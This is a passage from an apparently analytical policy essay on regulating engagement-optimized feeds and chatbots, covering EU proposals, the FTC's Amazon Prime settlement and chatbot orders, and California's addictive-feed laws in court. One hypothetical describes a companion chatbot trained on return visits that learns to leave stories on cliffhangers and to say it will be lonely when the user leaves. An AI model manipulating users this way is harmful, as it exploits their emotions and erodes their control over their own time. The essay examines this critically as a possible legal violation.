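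A rule on *likely effect* applies whatever the managers intended. Suppose a holdout experiment finds that 9% of teenagers with the current feed often try to stop watching and can't, compared with 6% of those with last year's. The regulator then has good evidence that the current feed encourages compulsive use, whichever metric the company was maximizing. But it must still decide whether three percentage points are enough, and it has this evidence only if the company ran the experiment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wanted the Commission's guidelines to recommend such comparisons for minors, with particular attention to those at risk. Without these comparisons, the regulator would have to argue from studies of other apps.

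A rule on *input signals*, like Article 10, forces the app to ignore what she has watched. It now gives 100 points to any video on a topic she has chosen, then adds one point for each second that adults watch on average:

score = 100 · (chosen topic) + adults' average seconds

The feud scores 180, the lesson 135 and the fight 60. The fight has dropped from first place to last, which is an improvement. But the feud still ranks above the lesson, even though she is more than twice as likely to call the lesson worth watching. Engagement still determines which video comes first within the subject she said she prefers. Rijo describes Article 10 as covering signals from a minor's own behavior, so whether adults' watch times are a loophole will depend on the final wording.

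The company can also test different topic bonuses and keep the one that produces the most viewing. With a bonus of 20 points, the feud scores 100, the fight 60 and the lesson 55, which puts the fight back above the lesson. The company could argue that 20 is the largest number in the formula. A regulator could answer that the 45 seconds between the feud and the lesson count for more than twice as much, so her preference doesn't have primary weight. The regulator seems right, but it would need to see the formula to make this argument.

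The input rule also has a drawback, because the app can no longer use her watch time to detect misleading titles. It could ask her about them instead, but teenagers may not answer many surveys. This favors the guidelines' best-interests exception, even though companies could use it to excuse themselves.

A rule on *features* would turn off autoplay without changing the order of the videos. The fight would still come first, but she would have to tap for each new video. If that means she watches 12 videos before bed instead of 30, the feature rule helps her sleep more than the signal rule does. An inspector could also check it in a minute with a phone.

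None of these rules requires the app to put the lesson first. That would mean ranking by the last column, which depends on survey answers and a model that predicts them. The KIDS Act partly compensates by combining rules. An app that met Article 10 by choosing the most gripping guitar videos could still breach Article 9 if teenagers began watching compulsively, and the listed features would give the regulator an easy place to start.

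### The dispute over the category

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes that "addictive design" is a sound category. The objection has some force, because people also stay up too late reading good novels, and a feature that keeps some users on an app longer than they want can save others a few taps. A law that treats heavy use as evidence of addiction penalizes companies for making products that people like.

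Parliament's evidence leaves room for doubt. In its resolution, Parliament reports that 78% of 13- to 17-year-olds check their devices at least hourly, and that one in four children and young people show "problematic" or "dysfunctional" smartphone use that mirrors addiction. Teenagers may check their phones every hour just because their friends send a lot of messages. Parliament also cites a correlation between excessive social media use and poor impulse control, but either could cause the other. The addiction that it says the World Health Organization recognizes is to gaming.

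But Baranowska and Malgieri's proposal on digital well-being would distinguish a novel from a feed fairly well, because it depends on how far people lose control of their time, and most people who stay up late reading a novel are glad they did. The objection applies more to Article 9's word "excessive" than to "compulsive", because somebody has to decide how much is too much.

Consumer-law scholars have another reason to think the category can work, which is that consumer law already prohibits unfair pressure on people's decisions, whether or not those people are ill. *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* favors using consumer law, but it is unclear what that law covers. According to the European Parliament, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law in this area, bans dark patterns in general, but its blacklist of specific practices doesn't mention digital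 interfaces. This leaves companies, consumers and authorities unsure what is prohibited. A named category with listed features would reduce that uncertainty and answer the complaint that TikTok and Meta are facing charges under rules nobody had spelled out.

The category could still misdirect regulators. Infinite scroll and streaks are easy to photograph and list, so regulators may spend their time on them and not examine the ranking model, which picks the next video. The KIDS Act at least has a separate article on recommenders.

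### Where the bills stand

Both bills were still proposals in early December 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on each text before it becomes law. The European Commission has invited comments on the first bill (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*).

Parliament may push for stricter rules. It has asked for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and an age limit of 16, where the Commission proposed 15. The overlap between laws will also need attention. Galissaire notes that one feature could fall under the Digital Services Act, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, with different authorities responsible. For example, the KIDS Act would put companion chatbots under the AI Act's supervisors even when they are part of a social media app that other regulators oversee.

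The Digital Services Act took 22 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the EU would adopt the KIDS Act in July 2028 and the Digital Fairness Act that September. Companies would probably then get some time to prepare before the rules applied.

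## The Federal Trade Commission's dark-pattern cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has brought cases against manipulative design under laws that are older and more general than those the European Commission is proposing. Its largest case, against Amazon, concerned confusing buttons, but much of the FTC's evidence was about the metrics Amazon used to judge the teams responsible for them.

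### The agency's two laws

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For unfairness, Congress wrote a three-part test into the Act in 1994:

- The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury themselves.
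- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent under this test, or show that anyone was deceived.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, is narrower and covers online "negative options". Rijo (2026) defines these in *Explaining negative option billing* as sales terms that treat a customer's silence as consent to a charge. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is a common example. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can seek a civil penalty from a company that knowingly breaks ROSCA, which it generally can't do for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

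The main precedent for the Amazon settlement was the FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which was settled in December 2022. Under the unfairness test, the FTC alleged that a confusing arrangement of buttons led players to buy items while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview something. Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and the FTC alleged that Epic had used internal testing to make refunds harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and to stop charging players without their affirmative consent, but the settlement did not limit its efforts to keep them playing longer.

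### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes several versions of the checkout. In one from 2018, nonmembers saw a large orange button marked "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it enrolled them in a free trial of Prime, even if they then abandoned their order. To refuse, they had to click a less prominent blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Small print at the bottom of the page gave the monthly price and the condition that Prime would continue until they canceled. Another version preselected the delivery option that enrolled them, and its final page left the cost of Prime out of the order total.

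Amazon called its cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war. Joining took one or two clicks, but from 2016 until about April 2023, a member canceling on a computer had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The button marked "End Membership" only opened the process. Two pages of benefits, discounts and reminders followed, and then a page with five buttons. Only the last button ended the membership immediately. Members who had joined through a Fire TV device couldn't cancel on the device.

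Cancellations fell 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents reported by Vice. This figure doesn't separate members who probably took a discount and were happy with it from others who gave up or wrongly believed they had canceled. The FTC has a better measure, the share of people who entered Iliad, didn't cancel, and then used no Prime services for 30 days. Someone who stays for the benefits would normally use at least one of them. That share is blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

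### What Amazon's teams had to maximize

According to the FTC, Amazon judged the Prime organization by its number of subscribers and Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. Amazon judged a separate design group partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. Accidental sign-ups therefore improved the Prime organization's results but hurt the design group's. When the two teams met in September 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The FTC alleges that executives faced this question in four successive years.

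| Year | What employees proposed or tried | What executives did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Tested a clearer button, a plain "No Thanks" and a more visible price on a small share of shoppers | Ended the project because subscriptions suffered |
| 2019 | Warned in a memo that "customers sign up without knowing they did" | Allowed only improvements that didn't hurt sign-ups |
| 2020 | Made similar changes for US shoppers in September | Reversed them after Prime looked likely to miss its financial goals |
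| 2021 | Asked how easy it should be to join and to cancel | Made no changes at first, then agreed to some after the FTC demanded documents |

The condition set in 2019 was almost impossible to meet. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new members join by accident, and that a clearer button stops 8 of those accidents but also puts off 1 person who wanted Prime. Sign-ups fall by 9%, whereas a change that stops only one accident lowers them by 1%. Designs that prevent more accidental sign-ups therefore score worse, and a manager who must protect the total will reject the best ones first. If Amazon had counted only the members who meant to join, the count would have fallen by about 1%, and the company might well have kept the clearer button.

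Amazon staff wrote in a 2020 memo that projects to improve clarity reduced membership to "intentional and genuine members" and therefore always lost out to projects that increased membership. Neil Lindsay, the executive then responsible for Prime, allegedly told designers that people who unknowingly joined would see what a great program it was and stay.

The experiments were also strong evidence of knowledge, which the FTC needed for a civil penalty. Amazon had tested clearer versions and measured how many sign-ups it lost, so it couldn't easily say, as companies usually can, that it didn't realize a button was confusing. As with holdout experiments, though, the risk of creating such evidence may discourage companies from testing.

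### How the FTC got the documents

The FTC demanded information from Amazon in March 2021. Amazon proposed to search the files of eight employees, out of about 500 who might have had relevant information, and produced fewer than 9,000 documents in a year. Then Business Insider published leaked information about Prime, and the FTC realized that Amazon had left out some of the people who knew most. The FTC admits it might never have found out without the article.

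The FTC also accuses executives of labeling ordinary business messages as confidential legal advice. Amazon called the agency's claims "false on the facts" in a statement to Vice.

Facebook's point values also became public through a leak, but the FTC, unlike Facebook's outside critics, had the legal power to demand documents. It still needed to know whose files to search and for which words. Amazon's designers called preventing accidental sign-ups "clarity", so an investigator who searched only for "dark patterns" could have missed many relevant messages. A company's private names for its models and metrics would create a similar problem for an investigator looking for a chatbot's reward.

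### The settlement of September 2025

Amazon settled for $2.5 billion on September 25, 2025, the second day of a jury trial expected to last 30 days, according to Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm. The judge had already ruled that Amazon violated ROSCA by taking shoppers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The settlement consists of a $1 billion civil penalty and up to $1.5 billion for customers. Fortune (2025) reports that about 35 million people were affected and that each could receive up to $51. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Willkie (2025), another law firm, counts this as only the third ROSCA case in which the FTC has won a civil penalty.

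Amazon must now give shoppers a clear button to decline Prime, and it can't label that button as a refusal of free shipping. It must disclose the price and the automatic renewal during enrollment. Members must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming.

Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement equals about five weeks of Prime fees, which bring in $25 billion a year. It would be fairer to compare the settlement with what Amazon earned from people who never meant to join, but that figure isn't public. If Amazon earned less than $2.5 billion from them, the settlement made the practice unprofitable even before legal costs.

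These terms work well for a shopper who can't find how to decline or cancel Prime. But they leave Amazon free to judge Prime by its subscriber numbers and to keep members through better television, exclusive discounts or frequent reminders of what they would lose. Most of that is ordinary competition, but the team still has a reason to prefer whichever lawful page produces the most sign-ups, including accidental ones. A future order could require a company to estimate accidental sign-ups and report them whenever it changes the page. Amazon already had a way to do this, since it asked departing members whether they had meant to join.

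ROSCA also applies only when someone pays, so it doesn't cover a free feed or a free chatbot. It could cover a paid companion chatbot if a user had to cancel his subscription by telling the character, and the character spent ten minutes begging him to stay. That is hardly the simple way to stop charges that the law requires. ROSCA wouldn't apply if the character begged him not to close the app for the night.

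### The "click to cancel" rule

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have required sellers to make canceling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. Bode (2026), in *click to cancel*, blames a court full of Trump appointees and a wider effort to leave regulators powerless. The court said it struck down the rule because the FTC had not published a required preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The requirement applies to rules that will affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, and the FTC had initially estimated a smaller effect. The judges did not decide that the FTC lacked the power to require easy cancellation.

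Because ROSCA is a statute, it remained in force after the ruling, and the Amazon settlement followed eleven weeks later. Without the rule, which would have set a standard for everyone, the FTC must argue case by case about what counts as a "simple" way to cancel.

The FTC asked for comments on a petition to revive its click-to-cancel rule in December 2025 and began work on a replacement early in 2026. Cities and states have also acted. New York City announced its own rules in July 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the federal rule, has advised Mamdani. *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) finds widespread support for such laws around the country.

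The FTC would have to follow the same procedure for any rule against maximizing engagement. Such a rule would almost certainly cost the industry more than $100 million a year, so the FTC would have to estimate the costs of a less engaging feed or chatbot and compare them with alternatives. That would take time, but it would be useful because nobody has a good public estimate of those costs.

### The unfairness test and a chatbot trained for return visits

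Even without a specific rule, the FTC could try to apply the unfairness test to an optimization objective. The case would be novel, but the test covers any "act or practice", and choosing what to reward in training is arguably a practice.

Suppose a company trains a free companion chatbot with a high reward whenever the user comes back within a day. Without being told to, the chatbot learns to break off stories at exciting points and to say that it will be lonely when the user leaves. It has two million users, and the company has kept a random group on an earlier version that it trained differently. In a survey, 3% of people with the new version have repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, compared with 2% of those with the old one. That suggests about 20,000 more people have lost some control over their use.

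The FTC would first have to show **substantial injury**. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, this includes harm to money, health or safety, and a small harm to a large number of people can qualify. Emotional distress alone is ordinarily not enough. Lost time is harder to establish as an injury, because an extra 15 minutes a day might be a loss to one user and a pleasure to another. The FTC would have a stronger case if it showed that the 20,000 people sleep less or miss work. It could also point to serious harms such as self-harm, but it would then have to show that the training contributed, since people may turn to a companion because they are already unhappy. The company's experiment can help show effects on common problems such as lost sleep, but suicides are too rare for a comparison like this to detect an effect.

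For adults, the case is weakest on the next requirement, that users **can't reasonably avoid** the injury. A shopper can't avoid a charge she doesn't know about, but someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night knows he is doing it and can delete the app. The FTC could answer that he doesn't know the company's training favored the sad goodbye because it brings people back, and that dependence weakens his ability to leave. Both arguments are reasonable, but a judge may think that an adult who watches his use climb for months has had enough warning. Children have a much better claim because they are less able to recognize the problem or act on it.

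Disclosure could even help the company. If the app told users plainly that it had been trained to bring them back, the company could argue that anyone who stayed had chosen to accept the risk. The FTC should resist that argument, because few people would understand from such a notice how a friendly character might affect them, but the case would be harder to win than one about a hidden reward.

The last step is to weigh the injury against **offsetting benefits**. The relevant benefits are those of training for return visits. Companions comfort lonely people, and some users would say that theirs has helped them through a terrible year, but the earlier version of the chatbot might provide nearly as much comfort. If users of both versions are equally satisfied, the new training has probably added little for them. The company could legitimately reply that the additional visits pay for the free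 service, but it would need to show that it couldn't afford to run the earlier version.

The FTC would therefore have a plausible case on behalf of children and a difficult one on behalf of adults. Both cases would depend heavily on an experiment that the company had no duty to run. A state law written for chatbots can avoid this balancing test.

A deception charge may be easier to bring. If the company advertises that it designs the chatbot for users' well-being but trains it only to bring them back, the FTC could argue that the advertisement misleads people about something important. The FTC would have to prove what the chatbot was rewarded for in training, but not that anyone became dependent. The company could avoid this charge in future by promising less in its advertising.

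### The orders to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC used another of its powers, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions for a study. The orders, which the commissioners approved 3-0, focus on children and teenagers. The FTC says they don't need a specific law enforcement purpose.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave the companies 45 days to answer. Several of its questions come close to the optimization objective:

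- whether the company has linked its earnings to measurements of how much people use the chatbot
- what it has done or plans to do to make chats longer or more frequent, including features that are merely likely to have that effect
- how it trained, fine-tuned and tested the product
- what its research, including A/B tests, has found about harm or about engagement
- which metrics and thresholds it used when it assessed the product for harm, and who approved the release

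The companies must also report monthly how many minutes people spend with the chatbot, by age group, for the median user and for users at the 75th and 95th percentiles. Asking for percentiles is sensible because an average of 20 minutes a day could describe either a million people who each chat for 20 minutes, or 950,000 who chat for 10 minutes and 50,000 who chat for three and a half hours. The second case should worry a regulator much more, and the 95th percentile is far more likely than the average to reveal it.

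The order doesn't mention reward models or ask for the formula used in training. A company could write, for example, that it fine-tuned the model on human preferences, without explaining whether people preferred the answers or merely replied to them. The FTC could follow up, since the order requires detailed descriptions and supporting documents. But an explicit question about what the training rewarded would have been harder to evade.

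As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published its chatbot report. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029, when the models it describes would be long out of date. The FTC must also present confidential commercial information in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers may learn that some companies link revenue to longer chats without learning which ones.

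In a more recent investigation with a different focus, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and doesn't mention engagement. Unlike the study, this investigation could lead directly to a lawsuit.

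### Orders to delete models

If the FTC won a case about how a chatbot was trained, requiring an interface change such as a new cancel button would not fix the problem. The agency has sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and required it to delete the resulting models and some of the photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC's reasoning is that a company shouldn't benefit from data it had no right to use.

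This doesn't fully apply to a case about an objective, because the company may have obtained all its data lawfully and then optimized for the wrong thing. The closer precedent is the case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2023 the FTC treated Rite Aid's careless use of the system as unfair, barred it for five years from using facial recognition for security, and required it to delete the images and the models derived from them.

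An order against the chatbot company in the example would have to specify how much to delete. The company probably started with a general language model and trained it further to bring users back. Deleting the general model would destroy a lot of expensive work unrelated to return visits. But if the order covered only the final version, it might achieve little, because the company could keep the reward model and produce a similar chatbot within weeks. A sensible order would cover the final version, the reward model and any newer model trained on the chatbot's answers, which could have learned the same sad goodbyes.

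The order would also have to forbid the company from using the same reward again. Otherwise the company could delete everything and start over with the same objective. The restriction would have to cover the launch metric too, because the company could still release whichever new version brought the most people back. The FTC would then need continued access to the company's training records and test results, and staff who could understand them.

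## American addictive-feed laws and the First Amendment

A state legislature can ban a kind of feed directly and so avoid the balancing that the FTC's unfairness test requires. New York and California did this in 2024 for users under 18, with an exception for parental consent. Both laws define an "addictive feed" by its use of data about the user, not by what it maximizes. Technology companies have been challenging California's law since soon after it passed, arguing that ranking is speech.

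### A definition based on data

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, covers feeds that recommend, select or prioritize several pieces of user-generated or user-shared media based "in whole or in part" on information associated with the user or the user's device (Public.Law, *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*). Exceptions include posts from accounts the user has asked to follow and some search results. A company can't provide a covered feed to someone it knows is a minor unless a parent consents (Public.Law, *Health and Safety Code section 27001*). From January 1, 2027, it must first reasonably determine that a user is not a minor.

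The New York State Senate's *SAFE for Kids Act* takes the same approach and also limits overnight notifications. The act covers ranking based on a minor's past engagement, and seemingly also ranking based on demographics or known interests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act*.

A likely reason for this choice is that outsiders can check it. An inspector could open 20 accounts for 15-year-olds, watch only football on half of them and only cooking on the other half, and compare the feeds the next day. If the football accounts consistently get more football, the app is using their history. The inspector doesn't need ranking weights or launch metrics, and switching the app's objective from watch time to retention wouldn't help the company pass the test.

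The drawback is that using personal data is different from maximizing engagement. Suppose an app asks teenagers which videos were worth their time, predicts each teenager's answers from their history and ranks videos by those predictions. California would treat this as an addictive feed, even though the app is not trying to maximize engagement. A feed that showed everyone the same 20 videos with the longest average watch time would fall outside the definition. A chatbot's replies would also fall outside it, because they are not media that users generated or shared. Legislators have written separate bills for chatbots.

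The parental exception also gives platforms a commercial reason to press families for consent. SB 976 required companies to report each year how many minors used their services and how many of those minors' parents had opted out of the restrictions. Those figures would have shown whether the ban was having much effect, but a court blocked the requirement.

### What the Supreme Court left open

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X. The Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. In 1974, the Court had ruled that Florida could not force a newspaper to publish replies from candidates the paper had criticized.

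But in a footnote in *Moody*, the Court set aside the question of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked in a concurrence what would follow if an algorithm showed users only what it predicted they would like. She thought technology might weaken the connection between a platform's output and human judgment.

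The First Amendment protects a company's ranking of a feed only if the feed expresses something. If it does, the level of scrutiny depends on whether the law regulates speech based on its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, so the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier to survive.

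### NetChoice v. Bonta

NetChoice sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, over SB 976 in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), by Judge Edward Davila, left the feed restrictions in place but blocked some other provisions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the whole law during the appeal and ruled on September 9, 2025.

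In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the court said that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it implements human editorial directions. An algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is probably protected, while one that responds only to users' behavior "probably is not expressive". The court didn't decide where any particular feed falls on this spectrum.

NetChoice lost on the feed restrictions for two procedural reasons. It had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law across all its applications, so it had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. That would have required evidence about every kind of service the law might cover. Judge Nelson wondered whether the law covered the websites of ESPN, *The Wall Street Journal*, Chess.com and Airbnb. NetChoice also tried to argue on behalf of particular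 members, but the court held that those members would have to take part and explain how their algorithms worked.

| What SB 976 requires for minors | What the courts have decided |
|---|---|
| No feed based on the user's data without parental consent | Davila refused to block it in 2024 and again in 2026 |
| By default, one hour a day of such feeds, and a setting for a feed without personalization | The same |
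| No notifications at certain hours by default | Davila blocked it in 2024, and California did not appeal |
| Annual figures on minors and parental consent | The same |
| Like counts hidden by default | The Ninth Circuit ordered Davila to block it in 2025 |
| Private accounts by default | The Ninth Circuit let it stand |
| Age checks from 2027 | The Ninth Circuit found the challenge premature |

California's rule on like counts triggers strict scrutiny because a like count is information that the platform conveys to its users, so requiring the platform to hide it restricts content. The Ninth Circuit thought the rule failed that test because California could encourage voluntary filters instead. But it found the Act as a whole content-neutral, so the feed restrictions might survive intermediate scrutiny even if a later court decides that the feeds are speech.

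Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own cases. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that people use its services for protected speech on almost any subject. On August 5, 2026, Davila again refused to block the feed restrictions (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He found the companies unlikely to win but noted that further evidence could change the result. Later that month he refused to suspend the restrictions during the appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

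New York's law has moved more slowly. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues the necessary rules, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1500* (2024) still included that condition in February 2026. The rules must specify, among other things, which age-checking methods are commercially reasonable and technically feasible. The state has also reused the law's definition of an addictive feed in another article of its business law, where Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520* lists autoplay and infinite scroll as addictive features alongside addictive feeds.

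Twenty-four other states, including Texas and Massachusetts, and the District of Columbia supported California before the Ninth Circuit in 2025. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. In a post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *netchoice*, Mike Masnick accuses the court of relying on selected horror stories and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated. The Ohio case wasn't about ranking, so it offers limited guidance on whether a feed is speech.

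### Whether a personalized feed expresses anything

The companies argue that people make expressive decisions throughout the process. Employees write the content standards, choose the objective and monitor the results. TikTok says that recommending a video conveys that the video fits TikTok's values and that the user will find it informative or entertaining. YouTube and Meta claim similar messages. They also argue that moderation and personalization are too intertwined to separate, and Meta argues that the footnote in *Moody* does not apply to Facebook, because its feed includes moderation.

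Davila didn't accept this. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that the person will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good. He adopted an argument from the hearing that the companies promise users something interesting but let an algorithm decide what that is. A ban on hate speech is different because people at the company have made the decision themselves.

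Separating moderation from personalization seems right. Each company first removes videos that break its rules and then ranks what is left, and SB 976 restricts only the ranking. The two can conflict when a recommender promotes harmful videos that moderators missed. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at a hearing in June, California gave the example of a girl who passed out after the app recommended her a "blackout challenge" video.

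The argument that a feed merely reflects what its users want is weaker. In the first section's example, changing only the reply weight, which the company chose, reverses the order of the two posts. The result also does not always match what people want. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that its algorithm picked for them.

California argues in court that feeds merely reflect users' preferences, yet it passed the law because feeds keep children using apps in ways that harm them. These positions are in slight tension, but the state can reconcile them by distinguishing what people do from what they would choose on reflection. A feed that exploits a child's habits needn't express the company's opinion about anything, much as few people would see a message in a supermarket's decision to put candy by the checkout.

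Some choices of weights come closer to expressing a message. Facebook's 2018 formula favored "meaningful" interactions between friends and family, which is a judgment about what is valuable. A court might protect that formula more readily than one built only to maximize watch time. Courts would need to look at how a feed actually works, because otherwise companies could gain protection just by describing their engagement formulas as serving higher values.

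The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2025) argued in support of California that using surveillance data to generate feeds isn't expressive. In a later brief, which Davila quotes, EPIC and legal scholars wrote that such systems "evaluate users, not messages". In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) views the ruling as harmful to the platforms' speech rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

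Calvert's point about minors is probably harder for California to answer. Teenagers have First Amendment rights, and Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, objects that they would need a parent's permission to see recommended posts from other users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, where Mackey works, made this argument in a brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Davila answers that minors can still search for anything on the platform. But YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a teenager can't search for something she doesn't know exists. A 16-year-old who posts her songs also depends on recommendations to reach strangers her own age. Still, she can follow people and see unpersonalized recommendations, and her parents can turn the personalized feed back on.

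### What lawsuits have revealed about objectives

Because the Ninth Circuit insisted on facts about each feed, the companies had to file declarations explaining how their feeds work in order to argue that they are expressive. Meta's expert described models that predict the probability of a like, a comment or a completed video, and a system that combines these predictions into one score. A YouTube vice president stated that its recommender is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". According to Davila, the companies also argued that people had chosen maximizing engagement as an objective, because the companies wanted it treated as a human decision.

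These statements are more informative than the notices platforms publish under Europe's Digital Services Act, which need not name an objective, but they are selective. Meta named some of its predictions, but Davila's account does not give their weights. YouTube has not disclosed how it measures "long-term user satisfaction," which could mean survey answers or the number of people who return.

Lawsuits over harm can force companies to disclose internal emails, research and targets that they would rather keep private. Plaintiffs can demand these in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 social media addiction suits were pending in federal court in August 2026. Plaintiffs had already won such a case that March, when a jury returned a verdict against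 Meta and YouTube.

Meta's main hope of avoiding more trials was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs say their claims concern the apps' design. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in August 2026 without deciding how Section 230 applies. It also refused to stop a trial in a case that state attorneys general filed in 2023 over features that they say drive excessive use by children (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt*, 2026).

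Four states were demanding $1.4 trillion from Meta, about seven years of its revenue. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child-safety claims by dozens of states, Net Influencer reports. The maximum is about a month of Meta's revenue, but more than seven times what Amazon paid over Prime and more than the largest fine Meta could face for one violation of the Digital Services Act.

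California's legislature later summarized such documents in findings reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026). It wrote that increasing the time that young users spend had been "a central business objective" and that companies had tried to attract users at younger ages. It also wrote that employees had compared their products to slot machines, and that internal research had shown that minors have limited ability to regulate their own use. Legislators wrote these findings to justify a new law, so the summary isn't neutral, and it doesn't distinguish between companies.

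A company can use a target for time spent as a launch metric, and outsiders can rarely detect this from the feed or the code. But a plaintiff's lawyer can find the target in a presentation about next year's goals and then ask an executive about it in front of a jury.

Disclosure through litigation comes late and irregularly. The states waited three years for a trial date, and by then a company may have replaced its targets and its recommender. The public mostly learns what lawyers on one side thought would persuade a jury, and a settlement can keep the remaining documents confidential. A regulator who wants to know what a platform maximizes today needs something quicker, such as the FTC's power to demand documents.

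In the United States, a general duty to publish objectives might also conflict with the First Amendment. Davila blocked SB 976's annual reporting requirement even though the reports would have contained only statistics, and a company ordered to publish its ranking weights would surely cite that decision. Discovery is easier to defend because a judge can limit it to what a particular dispute requires.

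### Would a ban on maximizing engagement do better in court?

The documents helped California pass a stricter law, AB 1709. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the lawsuits had "put the industry's own documents in front of the country". The state senate passed it 39 to 0 on August 31, and it became law on September 10.

AB 1709 bans addictive features for users under 16. It defines these as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use", and lists addictive feeds and autoplay. The attorney general can add others by regulation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have barred under-16s from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. An earlier draft summarized by the California State Assembly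 also covered any feature that learns from users' behavior "in order to prolong engagement", which would have applied to optimization objectives much more directly.

A clear advantage of banning engagement maximization, rather than regulating the use of data, is that the ban can leave protected editorial choices alone. For example, on a site where teenagers publish short stories, editors might pick the best 100 each week and software might match those to each reader's tastes. SB 976 would treat the result as an addictive feed, even though the First Amendment protects the editors' choices. A ban on maximizing engagement would not affect the site. It would also target the decision that Davila found the companies had not shown to be expressive. EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta* already frames the dispute over SB 976 as whether a company has a right to show people whatever will maximize their time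 on its site, but the statute's definition of an addictive feed doesn't mention time spent.

But a ban that named only engagement could cover too much. Tabloid editors choose front pages to attract readers, and no American court would let a state forbid that. The platforms already rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions on using data about doctors' prescriptions to market drugs. The data made the marketing more effective. Davila distinguished the case because the drug companies had a message of their own. A law against holding people's attention would give platforms a stronger argument, since it would penalize speech for being effective. The legislature could limit the ban to automated feeds tailored to each user, but then it would need something like the data definition anyway.

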